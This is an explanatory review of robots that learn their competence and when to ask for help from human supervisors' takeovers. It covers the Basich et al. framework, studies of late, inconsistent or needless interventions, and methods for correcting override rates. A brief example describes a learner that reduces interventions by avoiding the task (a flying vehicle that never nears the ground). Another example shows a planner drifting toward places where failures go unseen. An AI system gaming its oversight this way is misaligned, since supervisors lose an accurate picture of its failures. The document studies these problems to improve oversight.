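To find out whether it could manage with less help, the robot has to try a level of autonomy it hasn't used before, which could be dangerous. It therefore needs a human's permission for every such trial, and it can propose only a level adjacent to one already permitted. For example, a car may have permission to overtake parked trucks under supervision. If its supervisor almost never intervenes by day in light traffic, the car can request permission to overtake unsupervised in those conditions.

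This rule guarantees that the robot never works at a level its supervisor would forbid, provided that its initial permissions were acceptable to her. The guarantee holds because she has to approve every addition. But the rule offers no protection if she approves something dangerous.

### Competence depends on the supervisor

In this system, competence is a level of autonomy rather than a success rate. It is the level that would have the lowest overall cost if the robot knew exactly how likely the human was to give each response.

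*Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) sets costs for a simulated car that illustrate what follows from this definition. Full human control costs 10 units, answering a request costs 2, and watching costs 1. A disapproval adds 3 and an override adds 10. Suppose the same costs apply when two supervisors watch the same robot at the same door. One objects to 5% of the robot's attempts to open the door, and the other, who distrusts robots, objects to 95%. Neither allows the robot to work unsupervised, and after a disapproval it hands over control, at a further cost of 10.

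| Level of autonomy | Trusting supervisor | Distrustful supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Verified | 2 + 0.05 × 13 = 2.65 | 2 + 0.95 × 13 = 14.35 |
| Supervised | 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.95 × 10 = 10.5 |

The robot's arm and software are the same under both supervisors, but its competence is supervised autonomy with the trusting one and no autonomy with the distrustful one. Basich and colleagues define competence for the human and the robot together, so they conclude that the system is only as competent as its supervisor believes it to be.

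Defining competence this way avoids an arbitrary pass mark, such as calling a robot competent once it succeeds 95% of the time. It also lets a robot stay within limits whose causes it can't detect. For example, a delivery robot doesn't need to sense black ice if its supervisor reliably stops it on frosty mornings.

The measure can't distinguish a clumsy robot from a capable one with a nervous supervisor. An overly trusting supervisor is more dangerous. The planner penalizes any collision that its own model predicts, but if the model leaves out black ice and the supervisor doesn't know about the ice either, she won't object, and the system will rate the robot as competent to cross it. Researchers in naturalistic decision making run a similar risk when they identify experts by their reputation among colleagues.

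### What the theorem guarantees

Basich and colleagues proved that the system will eventually use the best level of autonomy for every action in every situation, if four assumptions hold:

- The supervisor is consistent, so the same action in the same situation usually gets the same response.
- The probability of each response stays the same over time.
- Every combination of situation and action keeps coming up.
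- The robot can reach the best level from its starting permissions through steps that the supervisor would allow.

The argument relies on the law of large numbers. As signals accumulate, the recorded frequency of each response approaches the true probability that the supervisor will give it. Eventually, another signal is so unlikely to change the robot's choice of level that it has almost no expected value. The robot then stops exploring and settles on the optimal permitted level.

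The theorem doesn't specify how long this takes. If a supervisor would override 5% of a robot's road crossings, there is a 36% chance that she won't override any of the first 20. Twenty crossings without an override are therefore weak evidence that she would never override one.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the robot will become good at anything, since a robot that correctly learns to call for help at every door still satisfies it.

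The assumption that every situation keeps coming up is hard to reconcile with how the system is meant to behave. In a simulation based on the streets of Amherst, Massachusetts, the car learned to avoid the town centre and the university, where pedestrians, blocked views and single-lane roads made human help more likely. This saves the supervisor work, but the car then gets little further feedback there, so it would be slow to detect that she had come to trust it more. The hiring manager who never sees how rejected applicants would have done has the same problem. Feedback also stops when a robot works unsupervised, because nobody is there to override it.

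Real supervisors don't fully meet the other assumptions either. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) found that whether people step in depends on what the robot did earlier as well as on its current situation, and *Q-OIL* (2026) found that people's corrections are often poor.

### How many signals does it take?

Basich and colleagues had the simulated car make trips between randomly chosen places in Amherst. They repeated the test with four simulated supervisors who differed in consistency. With each one, the car ended up using the best level of autonomy in every situation it could reach.

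A supervisor who gave the right response 80% of the time had to supply about twice as many signals as one who was right 90% or 100% of the time. But a supervisor who started at 60% and improved by ten percentage points with each trip did nearly as well as the consistent ones. This case represents someone who at first understands the robot poorly but soon learns what it can do.

The system also reduced the supervisor's work. The number of signals rose steadily with each trip when the car always drove under supervision and learned nothing about its competence, but signals became less frequent when it did learn. On one fixed route, the car needed fewer than 40 signals to bring its average trip cost well below that of the always-supervised car.

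A simulated supervisor follows a rule the programmers wrote, apart from some deliberate noise. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the system can recover such a rule from the supervisor's responses, but they don't test whether a person's takeovers follow a rule that simple.

### Push doors and pull doors

Even sensible feedback can look random to a robot that doesn't register what the supervisor is reacting to. Suppose a robot can push doors open but can't pull them, and its planning model records only whether a door is open or closed. Its supervisor approves every attempt at a push door and refuses every attempt at a pull door. If the building has equal numbers of each, the robot records approval half the time and refusal the other half for what its model treats as the same situation.

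The robot's feedback profile will settle on a 50% chance of approval at every closed door. Like the confidence of Ames, the invented physician, that estimate is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution. The Brier score will stay at 0.25 however much feedback the robot gets. If the planning model included the type of door, and the supervisor gave the expected response 95% of the time, the score would fall to about 0.05.

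In Kahneman and Klein's terms, the building contains a valid cue, but the robot can't learn from that cue until its model includes it.

Data from a real car suggest that the problem is not limited to doors. Basich and colleagues analysed when two safety drivers overrode a self-driving prototype by braking or accelerating. For one driver, no single feature in the car's model had a correlation stronger than 0.40 with any kind of override. For the other, the strongest was 0.55. The two drivers also differed in which features went with which overrides, so a model fitted to one would have predicted the other badly. The model may have lacked an important feature, such as whether impatient drivers were queuing behind the car, but the modest correlations don't prove this, because a driver may respond to several features in combination.

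Designers could give the planner every feature the sensors can detect, but the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of features, and planning soon becomes impractical. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, proposed adding features only where the feedback suggests that one is missing. The method works in four steps:

1. Find a situation that the robot has met at least 30 times but in which it still can't predict the supervisor's response with confidence.
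2. Search the features that the planner isn't using for those most strongly correlated with her responses there.
3. Fit a new feedback profile that includes the best candidate, using three quarters of the recorded feedback.
4. Keep the feature only if the new profile predicts the remaining quarter better than the old one did.

The supervisor has no extra work, since the method reuses responses that she has already given.

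In a test on a simulated campus, the simulated supervisor's responses depended on a door's size, whether it opened by pushing or pulling, and the visibility at crosswalks. The supervisor also answered at random 5% of the time. In one building, the colour of each door was deliberately matched to its size, so the robot could have mistaken colour for the cause. When deliveries ran between randomly chosen rooms, the robot added the features that mattered and ended up using the best level of autonomy in nearly every situation. A robot that couldn't add features barely improved.

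In a second test, the robot made the same delivery repeatedly. The route crossed only one road, so the robot did not encounter enough variety to learn that visibility mattered at crosswalks.

In *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues had the supervisor also consider pedestrian traffic, which the robot couldn't measure. Over 200 simulated deliveries, the robot learned to use the time of day instead. This is a clever substitute, but it would mislead the robot on a public holiday. They also proved that the robot will eventually stop finding situations in which the supervisor's responses look random, but only if it has access to every feature she uses.

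The percentages need to be read carefully because most situations were easy. The robot that couldn't add features was already using the best level in about 93% of situations at the start, since most of the campus had no obstacles and it could drive there unsupervised. The improvement to nearly 100% came from the doors and crosswalks, which were a small share of the situations but included all of the risky ones.

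The team also tried the method on a small wheeled robot, a TurtleBot3, in a space with real obstacles. The robot first took the shortest route and needed help with a pull door. After adding the type of door to its model, it went through a push door instead, but then tried another pull door. It had too little evidence to tell whether its supervisor objected to all pull doors or just the first one. After another refusal, it took a longer route that used only push doors. One robot on one route can't show how well the method works in general, but the failed second attempt shows that a robot has to remember a refusal and also learn which other situations it applies to.

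### Learning when to ask for help

Later systems have used takeovers to train robots to decide when to request help. Many robots base this decision on an internal measure of uncertainty. For instance, a robot may run several versions of its control software and check how much their proposed actions differ. This measure resembles a feeling of confidence and can be wrong in the same ways. The versions may all propose the same bad action in a familiar place, or propose different actions in an unfamiliar place that the robot would have handled well.

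Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, trained a driving program to predict when an expert would take over. After an expert intervenes on two practice drives, the program learns to give a score of −1 to the expert's actions and +1 to any of its own actions that differ too much from the expert's. It then spreads these scores back to the moments before a correction, so it can request help before making the mistake. It requests help whenever the score is higher than 95% of the scores from situations in which it drove without the expert.

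Each method had 2,000 steps of expert involvement in a driving simulator, and the resulting programs then drove alone on new roads. Programs trained with the takeover predictor completed 82% of their drives, compared with 58% for a leading method based on uncertainty and 84% for the expert. Without the backward spread of scores, the takeover predictor's programs completed 57%, so much of the benefit seems to have come from asking the expert for help early. In one case, a car ahead turned suddenly and the expert would have intervened, but the uncertainty measure gave no warning.

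The expert in these experiments was a trained program, and Cai and colleagues assume that it always acts correctly. The result therefore shows that a record of good corrections can be a better guide to a robot's limits than the robot's internal uncertainty, but not how much worse the predictor becomes when the corrections are bad.

Other systems rely less on human takeovers. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) describes a robot that learns to predict errors in its own perception and uses these predictions to estimate where it will fail. The robot had over 80% fewer navigation failures than earlier competence-aware planners that lacked them.

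*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) describes a system for two-armed robots that compares camera images and the robot's next movement with a library of successful performances. If two checks in a row find nothing similar enough, the robot hands control to a human operator. It takes control back once its proposed movements match the library again. The operator's corrections then become training data.

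On seven tasks, such as folding a towel or packing a box, the robots' average success rate rose from 31% to 80% after two rounds of this training. If the operator chose when to take over and hand back control, it rose to 69%, and the corrections took about 50% more of the operator's time. Tang and Zhi suggest that people kept control for too long, which filled the training data with movements the robot could already make.

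In another test, the researchers moved a box five centimetres during the task. The robot handed over control in all ten of these trials and never did so unnecessarily in ten normal ones. With so few trials, its true detection rate could be as low as about 70%. The approach may also misclassify a good new way of doing a task as a mistake, because the system has learned only the old ways.

Researchers often judge such systems by how much less they depend on people. *ARMADA* (2025), which combines automatic failure detection with shared human control, reports that the rate of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points over two rounds of training, compared with 8.8 points for an earlier system called Sirius, but ARMADA started from a higher rate and so had more room to improve. A falling rate can also be misleading by itself. In an example from *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*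 (2026), a flying vehicle that is supposed to land can avoid interventions either by landing well or by never going near the ground.

### Will the human help?

A robot's prediction that it will fail doesn't show whether a person would do better. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a system to estimate how much progress an exploring robot would make with and without help. They used records of 134 simulated missions in tunnel-like environments, where human operators could guide the robot by marking points for it to drive to.

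The records alone can't show that an intervention helped. If a robot explores a large area after someone guides it, it might have done so anyway. Jiang and colleagues checked this by restarting the simulation from 40 selected moments, once with guidance and once without. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with guidance. The guidance came from a model of human operators, but the comparison still shows what the robot would have done if nobody had stepped in, which a record of takeovers can't show.

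Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a real four-legged robot outdoors while also checking the objects it had detected. Each person completed three ten-minute missions in random order: one without alerts, one with alerts triggered by simple rules (such as the robot standing still for 12 seconds), and one with alerts from the trained system.

| | No alerts | Simple rules | Trained system |
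|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by human help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload rating | 52 | 44 | 39 |

The trained system sent fewer alerts, and a larger share of them led to useful help. It mostly requested help when it predicted little progress alone, and among those situations it did so more often when it predicted that help would work. But the participants didn't trust it noticeably more than the simple rules. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a robot that calls for help when it stops moving is easier to understand than one that calls while it still appears to be doing fine.

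## When do human interventions mislead such a model?

A robot that learns its limits from human takeovers needs its supervisor to take over at the right moments. If she steps in when the robot is coping, it will later ask for help it doesn't need. If she misses a failure, the robot will record it as a success. Basich and colleagues' theorem assumes a fairly consistent supervisor who responds to the robot's current situation and action. Researchers have found that real supervisors often behave differently.

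### What prompts a takeover

Engineers who simulate a human supervisor often assume she will step in as soon as the robot takes a bad action. *Q-OIL* tested this assumption with eight people with experience controlling robots remotely. They watched a simulated arm learn three tasks, such as picking up a can, and could take control with a 3D mouse at any time. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps.

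To assess the timing of the takeovers, the researchers trained a separate program to do each task well and used it to estimate how well the robot was doing at each step. The program gave every situation a value, which is higher when fewer steps remain until success. If each remaining step multiplies the value by 0.99, a robot 50 steps from finishing has a value of 0.61, and one 40 steps away has a value of 0.67.

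The researchers first compared the robot's chosen action with the best one available. The gap was nearly the same whether or not a person took over, so single bad actions don't explain the takeovers. They then measured how much the value had risen over the last several steps. For every participant and every task, it had risen less before takeovers than at other times. People tended to tolerate a clumsy move if the robot was still making progress, and to take over when it stalled.

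The researchers turned this into a simple model. If V is the value now and V₀ is the value k steps ago, then:

- the chance of a takeover is α if V − V₀ < δ
- the chance of a takeover is β otherwise

Here α is the higher of the two chances, and δ is the least progress that people will usually accept. In the example above, a robot that needed 50 more steps ten steps ago should have gained 0.06 by now. If it still needs 50, it has gained nothing, and the model predicts that a takeover is likely.

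The researchers tested the model on data they had not used to set k and δ. The table gives their results as counts per 1,000 moments, 84 of which were interventions.

| Rule for predicting interventions | Moments flagged | Flagged moments with a real intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 84 | 7 |
| The robot's action is bad | 331 | 38 |
| Progress has stalled | 290 | 51 |

The progress rule is the best of the three, but more than four fifths of its alarms came when nobody intervened. The study's procedure may also have favoured it, because participants were supposed to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress.

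If people do respond to stalled progress, a competence model can place the problem in the wrong location. Suppose a robot stalls in a corridor for 20 seconds and then reaches a door it can open, but its supervisor has lost patience and takes over at the door. The robot's record will show an override at the door, although the trouble was in the corridor. Designers could reduce this error by including recent progress among the features the robot uses to predict the supervisor's response.

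### Do the corrections help?

A takeover shows that the supervisor wanted to intervene, but she may not do any better than the robot. In the same study, the actions people took after a takeover left the robot with about 3.2 times as many steps to the goal as the best action would have. When people demonstrated the whole task themselves, the ratio was 1.9. In 30% of the stretches under human control, the robot ended up further from success than it was when the person took over. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections.

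These figures are a reason not to treat every takeover as proof that the robot couldn't handle the situation and the human could. But they don't prove that so many takeovers were needless. People may have spotted real trouble and then fumbled with the 3D mouse. The program that supplied the values may also have been biased towards one way of doing the task, such as grasping an object from the left, and so undervalued a sound correction that approached from the right.

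### Late takeovers

Supervisors can also recognise a problem but react too late. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) model this delay by giving each of the robot's errors a penalty. The supervisor adds up the penalties over a recent window, such as the last 30 steps, and takes over when the total exceeds her threshold. A distracted or trusting supervisor has a higher threshold than an attentive one, so she lets more errors accumulate, but a single critical error can exceed even a high threshold.

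Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of delay by training a simulated humanoid on corrections from an expert program. They used three data sets of equal size that differed in how long the expert waited before intervening. With the longest delays, the humanoid scored 20% lower than with the shortest, and its runs ended early about three times as often. Late corrections are less useful because they start after the learner has already gone off course. If a supervisor takes the wheel just before a car hits a tree, the car learns how to avoid trees but not how to stay on the road. A competence model would similarly record that the car needs help near trees instead of at the bend where it left the road.

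Zhu and colleagues expect supervisors to wait longer as a robot improves, because they come to trust it to recover from small mistakes. They built this into their experiments by raising the target threshold during training, so they didn't measure whether trust has this effect. But people who supervised their simulated cars did react late without being told to, either because they were too slow or because they saw the car drifting and waited to see whether it would correct itself. Sometimes they took over too late to prevent a crash.

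If trust does make people wait longer before intervening, a robot can seem to have improved when it hasn't. Suppose a robot drifts off course 100 times. In 60 cases it recovers before the total error reaches 10, in 25 it recovers between 10 and 20, and in 15 it never recovers.

| Supervisor's threshold | Takeovers | Drifts that would have corrected themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 25 |
| 20 | 15 | 0 |

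When the supervisor's threshold rises from 10 to 20, the override rate falls from 40% to 15%, although the robot drives as before. The lower rate is more accurate in one respect, since it includes only the drifts that needed a human. But if the robot crashes when the total reaches 18, a supervisor who waits for 20 will be too late in all 15 cases.

### The same video, five times

Even one person's timing varies when the robot does the same thing. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 100 videos of a robot failing at 52 kinds of task. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would have stepped in. More than half of their interventions differed in timing by over ten frames, or a third of a second. For the less consistent operator, 13% differed by more than 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds.

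A third of a second hardly matters when a robot is folding a towel, but in 3.3 seconds a car at 30 miles an hour travels about 44 metres. After the first viewing, the operators knew how each video ended, which may have made them more consistent than real supervisors. But they had no robot to protect, so they may also have paid less attention. With only two operators, the test can't show how much supervisors vary in general. Because every video ended in failure, it could measure when the operators would step in but not how often they would interrupt a robot that was about to succeed.

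This variation also helps explain the progress model's many false alarms. If people can't reproduce their own timing, no rule can predict the exact moment of a takeover, and an alarm half a second early counts as a mistake.

### What the supervisor expects

A person usually has to decide whether to intervene before she sees what the robot does next. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, therefore model the decision as a comparison between what she would do and what she expects the robot to do:

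chance of intervening = Φ(H − E − c)

H is the value of her own action, E is the average value of the actions she expects from the robot, and c is the effort of taking over. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(2) is about 98%.

Korkmaz and Bıyık's example is a robot arm moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a kitchen counter. Suppose moving the arm away is worth 5 and taking over carries a penalty of 1. If the jar is glass and the supervisor expects the robot to knock it off, E might be 2, and the chance that she intervenes is Φ(2), or 98%. If the jar is plastic, knocking it off does less harm, so E might be 4.5, and the chance falls to Φ(−0.5), or 31%.

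Now suppose the jar is glass and the robot is about to hit it, but the supervisor trusts the robot to stop in time. She puts E at 5, so the chance that she intervenes is only 16%. The robot's actual next move doesn't appear in the formula, so her inaction shows only that she expected the robot to do well enough. Korkmaz and Bıyık treat inaction as a sign that the robot's actions were good, which is reasonable only if her expectations are accurate. They acknowledge that their model assumes this.

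In one test, ten people supervised a real robot arm as it tried to fit an eight-sided block through a hole. The model predicted their interventions better than a standard neural network or always guessing that nobody would intervene. The participants had watched the robot make three attempts beforehand, so they had some idea of what to expect. Someone who has watched a robot succeed for months may have a less accurate idea of what it will do in an unfamiliar room.

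Korkmaz and Bıyık's model uses only the current situation, but the *Q-OIL* participants responded to what had happened over several steps. The two findings are compatible if people use recent progress to predict what the robot will do next. A supervisor who has just watched three failed grasps will expect a fourth, even if the robot is now in a good position.

### Is the supervisor an expert?

A supervisor often takes over on intuition, when she feels that something is about to go wrong and has little time to work out why. Kahneman and Klein's two conditions should therefore apply to her as well as to fire commanders and nurses.

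The first condition is that the supervisor can perceive valid cues to a coming failure. A robot that keeps closing its gripper on empty air gives an obvious one. But when a robot plugs in a USB connector, its gripper may block her view, and an error of a millimetre can keep the plug from going in. Zhang and colleagues found that an earlier method of learning from takeovers did badly on this task. They suggest that the supervisor's interventions were late or wrong because she couldn't see well, though they didn't test this explanation. Cues can also differ within one job, so a supervisor may be an expert at anticipating failed grasps but a novice at anticipating slips.

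The second condition requires her to learn which of her judgments were wrong. If she doesn't step in, she learns at once that she was wrong if the robot crashes, or that it could cope if it recovers. But if she takes over, she never sees what the robot would have done. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) similarly note in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* that when an operator takes control of one of the company's self-driving cars, the outcome may differ from what the car would have achieved alone.

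Supervisors therefore seem unlikely to correct a habit of taking over needlessly, although none of these studies tested this. A nervous supervisor would learn least because she takes over before she can see whether the robot would have failed, just as the manager who rejects applicants never sees how they would have performed. Effort and boredom may still make her more patient over time, but this would happen whether or not the robot was reliable.

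Early figures from Google's self-driving cars suggest how common unneeded takeovers can be. Fortune (2016) reported 69 occasions on which a driver took control for safety reasons. When Google replayed them in a simulator, the car would have touched another object in only 13, or 19%. The other 56 takeovers weren't necessarily mistakes, because a driver who faces a one-in-five chance of a collision should take the wheel. But a competence model that counted all 69 as failures would overestimate the car's chance of hitting something by a factor of about five.

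### Few overrides in a dangerous place

A robot looks worse than it is when people take over needlessly, and better than it is when they miss its failures. These errors don't cancel out, because the amount of each varies from place to place.

Suppose a robot makes 100 trips moving packages in each of two warehouses, and would fail on ten of them if nobody stepped in. In the first warehouse, it fails by dropping packages, and the supervisor can usually see one starting to slip. In the second, it grips too hard and breaks the contents, often without denting the box.

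| | Failure is visible | Failure is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Trips that would fail without help | 10 | 10 |
| Failures the supervisor prevents | 9 | 2 |
| Needless takeovers | 3 | 0 |
| Override rate | 12% | 2% |
| Failures that still happen | 1 | 8 |

A model that learns from overrides will rate the robot as six times safer in the second warehouse, where it breaks eight times as many packages. The supervisor sees better in the first warehouse and so overrides the robot more often there, which lowers its safety rating.

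The planner may then make matters worse. With the penalties that Basich and colleagues set for their simulated car (1 for watching and 10 for an override), a supervised trip incurs an average penalty of 2.2 in the first warehouse and 1.2 in the second, so the planner will send the robot to the second when it has a choice. The fewer overrides there also strengthen the case for letting the robot work unsupervised. If the supervisor agrees, all ten failures will happen.

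More data won't fix this. After 10,000 trips the robot would have very precise estimates of the two override rates, but it would still rank the warehouses incorrectly.

California has dropped a similar measure for self-driving cars. Companies testing them used to report every time the automated mode was switched off, even for routine or precautionary reasons. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains rules the state's Department of Motor Vehicles finalized in 2026, these reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights." Companies must now report takeovers that respond to an actual failure of the driving system. Industry representatives had asked for this change, which also saves companies work. The new count excludes needless takeovers but still misses failures that no test driver notices. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen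 Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* adds that companies must report hard braking and vehicles that get stuck, which instruments can record without relying on a driver's judgment.

### Checking how runs turned out

The simplest remedy for missed failures is to check results separately from overrides. In the second warehouse, someone could open a random sample of 20 of the 98 boxes that the supervisor let through. Eight of the 98 contain broken goods, so the sample has an 85% chance of including at least one of them. The sample should be random because the supervisor is most likely to have already caught the boxes that look damaged.

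Experiments by Zhu and colleagues give some direct support for this. The researchers let a simulated car make extra drives unsupervised and automatically recorded each crash or departure from the road. When their training method used these drives along with the takeovers, 34% of the car's later highway drives ended in a crash or other serious error, compared with 50% when it used only the takeovers. A company can't let real cars crash to collect such data, but a warehouse could accept some broken mugs.

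The robot should also keep its record of results apart from its record of takeovers. The training method in *Q-OIL* rewards the robot for trying what people did after taking over. If this reward counted towards the robot's estimate of how well the task was going, the mistakes that led to the takeover would be credited too, and the robot would learn that getting into trouble is rewarded. *Q-OIL* therefore keeps a second estimate that depends only on whether the task succeeded. In simulation, performance fell as the reward increased without this separation, but stayed stable with it.

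### Finishing interrupted runs in simulation

Checking the result of a takeover can't show whether it was needed, because the person's actions helped produce that result. A simulation can show what the robot might have done without the takeover, as in Jiang and colleagues' test of guidance. Waymo has used simulation this way on a much larger scale.

Schwall and colleagues, who worked for Waymo, examined 6.1 million miles that its cars drove in Arizona in 2019 with an operator at the wheel. For each takeover, they gave the software the car's position, speed and sensor data from just before the takeover and simulated the next few seconds. They used the software version the car had been running, because later versions already incorporated lessons from these takeovers.

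The researchers then checked whether the simulated car would have overlapped with anyone else on the road. An overlap didn't always mean a collision, since other people would have reacted. Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the operator takes over and speeds up again. In a simple replay, the car behind may hit the slowing car, because the driver behind never had to brake in real life. The researchers therefore added a model of how that driver would have responded.

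In more than 99.9% of all switches out of automated mode, the simulated car touched nothing. Only a tiny fraction of those switches had to do with safety, so the figure doesn't measure how often operators' alarm was wrong. The replays also found 29 contacts that operators had apparently prevented, more than the 18 that actually happened over the same miles plus 65,000 driverless ones.

Schwall and colleagues call such simulations informative but not definitive, and the simulated results depend on assumptions about how quickly other drivers react. A replay also can't include a hazard that the sensors failed to record. If an operator takes over because she sees black ice, the simulated car may drive safely on a simulated dry road, and her takeover will look needless even though her judgment was good.

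Waymo used the replays to improve its software. A company could also show them to its operators, who would then get some of the feedback they miss by taking over. Ideally, it would ask operators how sure they were before showing them the replay, so they could learn which of their worries to trust as well as how often they were right.

### Measuring what the supervisor misses

If engineers know how often a supervisor catches failures and how often she takes over needlessly, they can correct the override rate. Let p be the share of runs that would fail, h the share of those failures that she catches, and f the share of good runs that she interrupts. Then:

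override rate = h × p + f × (1 − p)

p = (override rate − f) / (h − f)

In the first warehouse, h is 0.9 and f is 3/90, or 0.033, so p is (0.12 − 0.033) / (0.9 − 0.033), or 10%. In the second, h is 0.2 and f is zero, so p is 0.02 / 0.2, which is also 10%. The correction removes the false difference between the two warehouses.

To find h and f, engineers can stage failures among normal runs. Tang and Zhi did this with automatic monitors in their moved-box test, and their own system made no errors. An earlier monitor caught 80% of the staged failures but also raised a false alarm in 90% of the normal runs. Another caught only 40% and raised a false alarm in 80% of normal runs. Engineers could test human supervisors in the same way.

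The correction is unreliable when the catch rate is low, which is when it matters most. If a supervisor catches four of 20 staged failures, her true catch rate could be from about 6% to 44%. An override rate of 2% would then be compatible with a failure rate from 5% to 35%, even before allowing for chance in the override rate itself. She may also be more alert during a test than during ordinary work. And engineers can stage only the failures they have thought of, so neither the test nor the correction accounts for failures that nobody anticipated.

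### Allowing for delay and for different supervisors

When takeovers are late, engineers can ask supervisors how late they were. Zhu and colleagues used a four-point scale, from a minor mistake (1) to a crash that had already happened or was unavoidable (4). Their method then compares stretches of driving. If one supervisor took over after one stretch, and an equally strict or stricter supervisor let another pass, the first stretch must contain more error. From many such comparisons, the method estimates which actions caused the trouble, even if they came long before the takeover.

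The table shows how many simulated drives ended in a crash or other serious error, such as leaving the road.

| Training method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates the corrections | 85% | 36% | 45% |
| Treats inaction as approval | 100% | 30% | 44% |
| Allows for delay | 34% | 24% | 40% |

Allowing for delay helped most on the highway, where supervisors had intervened over 2,200 times, and only slightly at the intersection. Treating inaction as approval did severe harm on the highway but none in the other two settings. This assumption is risky when supervisors react late, because the model counts an error as good driving until they intervene.

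The supervisors' ratings seem to have been informative. When the researchers replaced the ratings with the delay they had asked for, 58% of highway drives ended badly instead of 34%. So supervisors could apparently tell afterward how late they had been, which is easier than knowing at the time because they had already seen whether the car crashed.

Zhang and colleagues deal with inconsistent timing without asking anyone for ratings. Their system estimates the range of outcomes an action might have instead of a single average. Suppose one action always scores 5, while another scores 10 half the time and −1 the other half, depending on when the supervisor steps in. The averages are close, at 5 and 4.5, but the second action is much riskier. While learning, the robot chooses actions whose worse outcomes are still acceptable. On a simulated box-arranging task, the full system succeeded 94% of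 the time, and success fell clearly when the researchers replaced the range with an average. The method makes a robot more cautious where supervisors' reactions vary, but it can't help where they never react, as with most of the crushed packages.

There is less evidence for modelling each supervisor separately. The differences between Basich and colleagues' two safety drivers suggest that one profile won't fit everyone. But separate profiles leave less data for each person, and the *Q-OIL* participants all tended to step in when progress stalled. A reasonable compromise would be to start with a shared model and adjust its thresholds for each supervisor as her record grows.

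Recordings are an easy way to set those thresholds. Several supervisors could watch the same videos, as Zhang and colleagues' operators did, but with successful runs mixed among the failures. Since the robot behaves identically each time, any difference in when they would take over must come from the supervisors.
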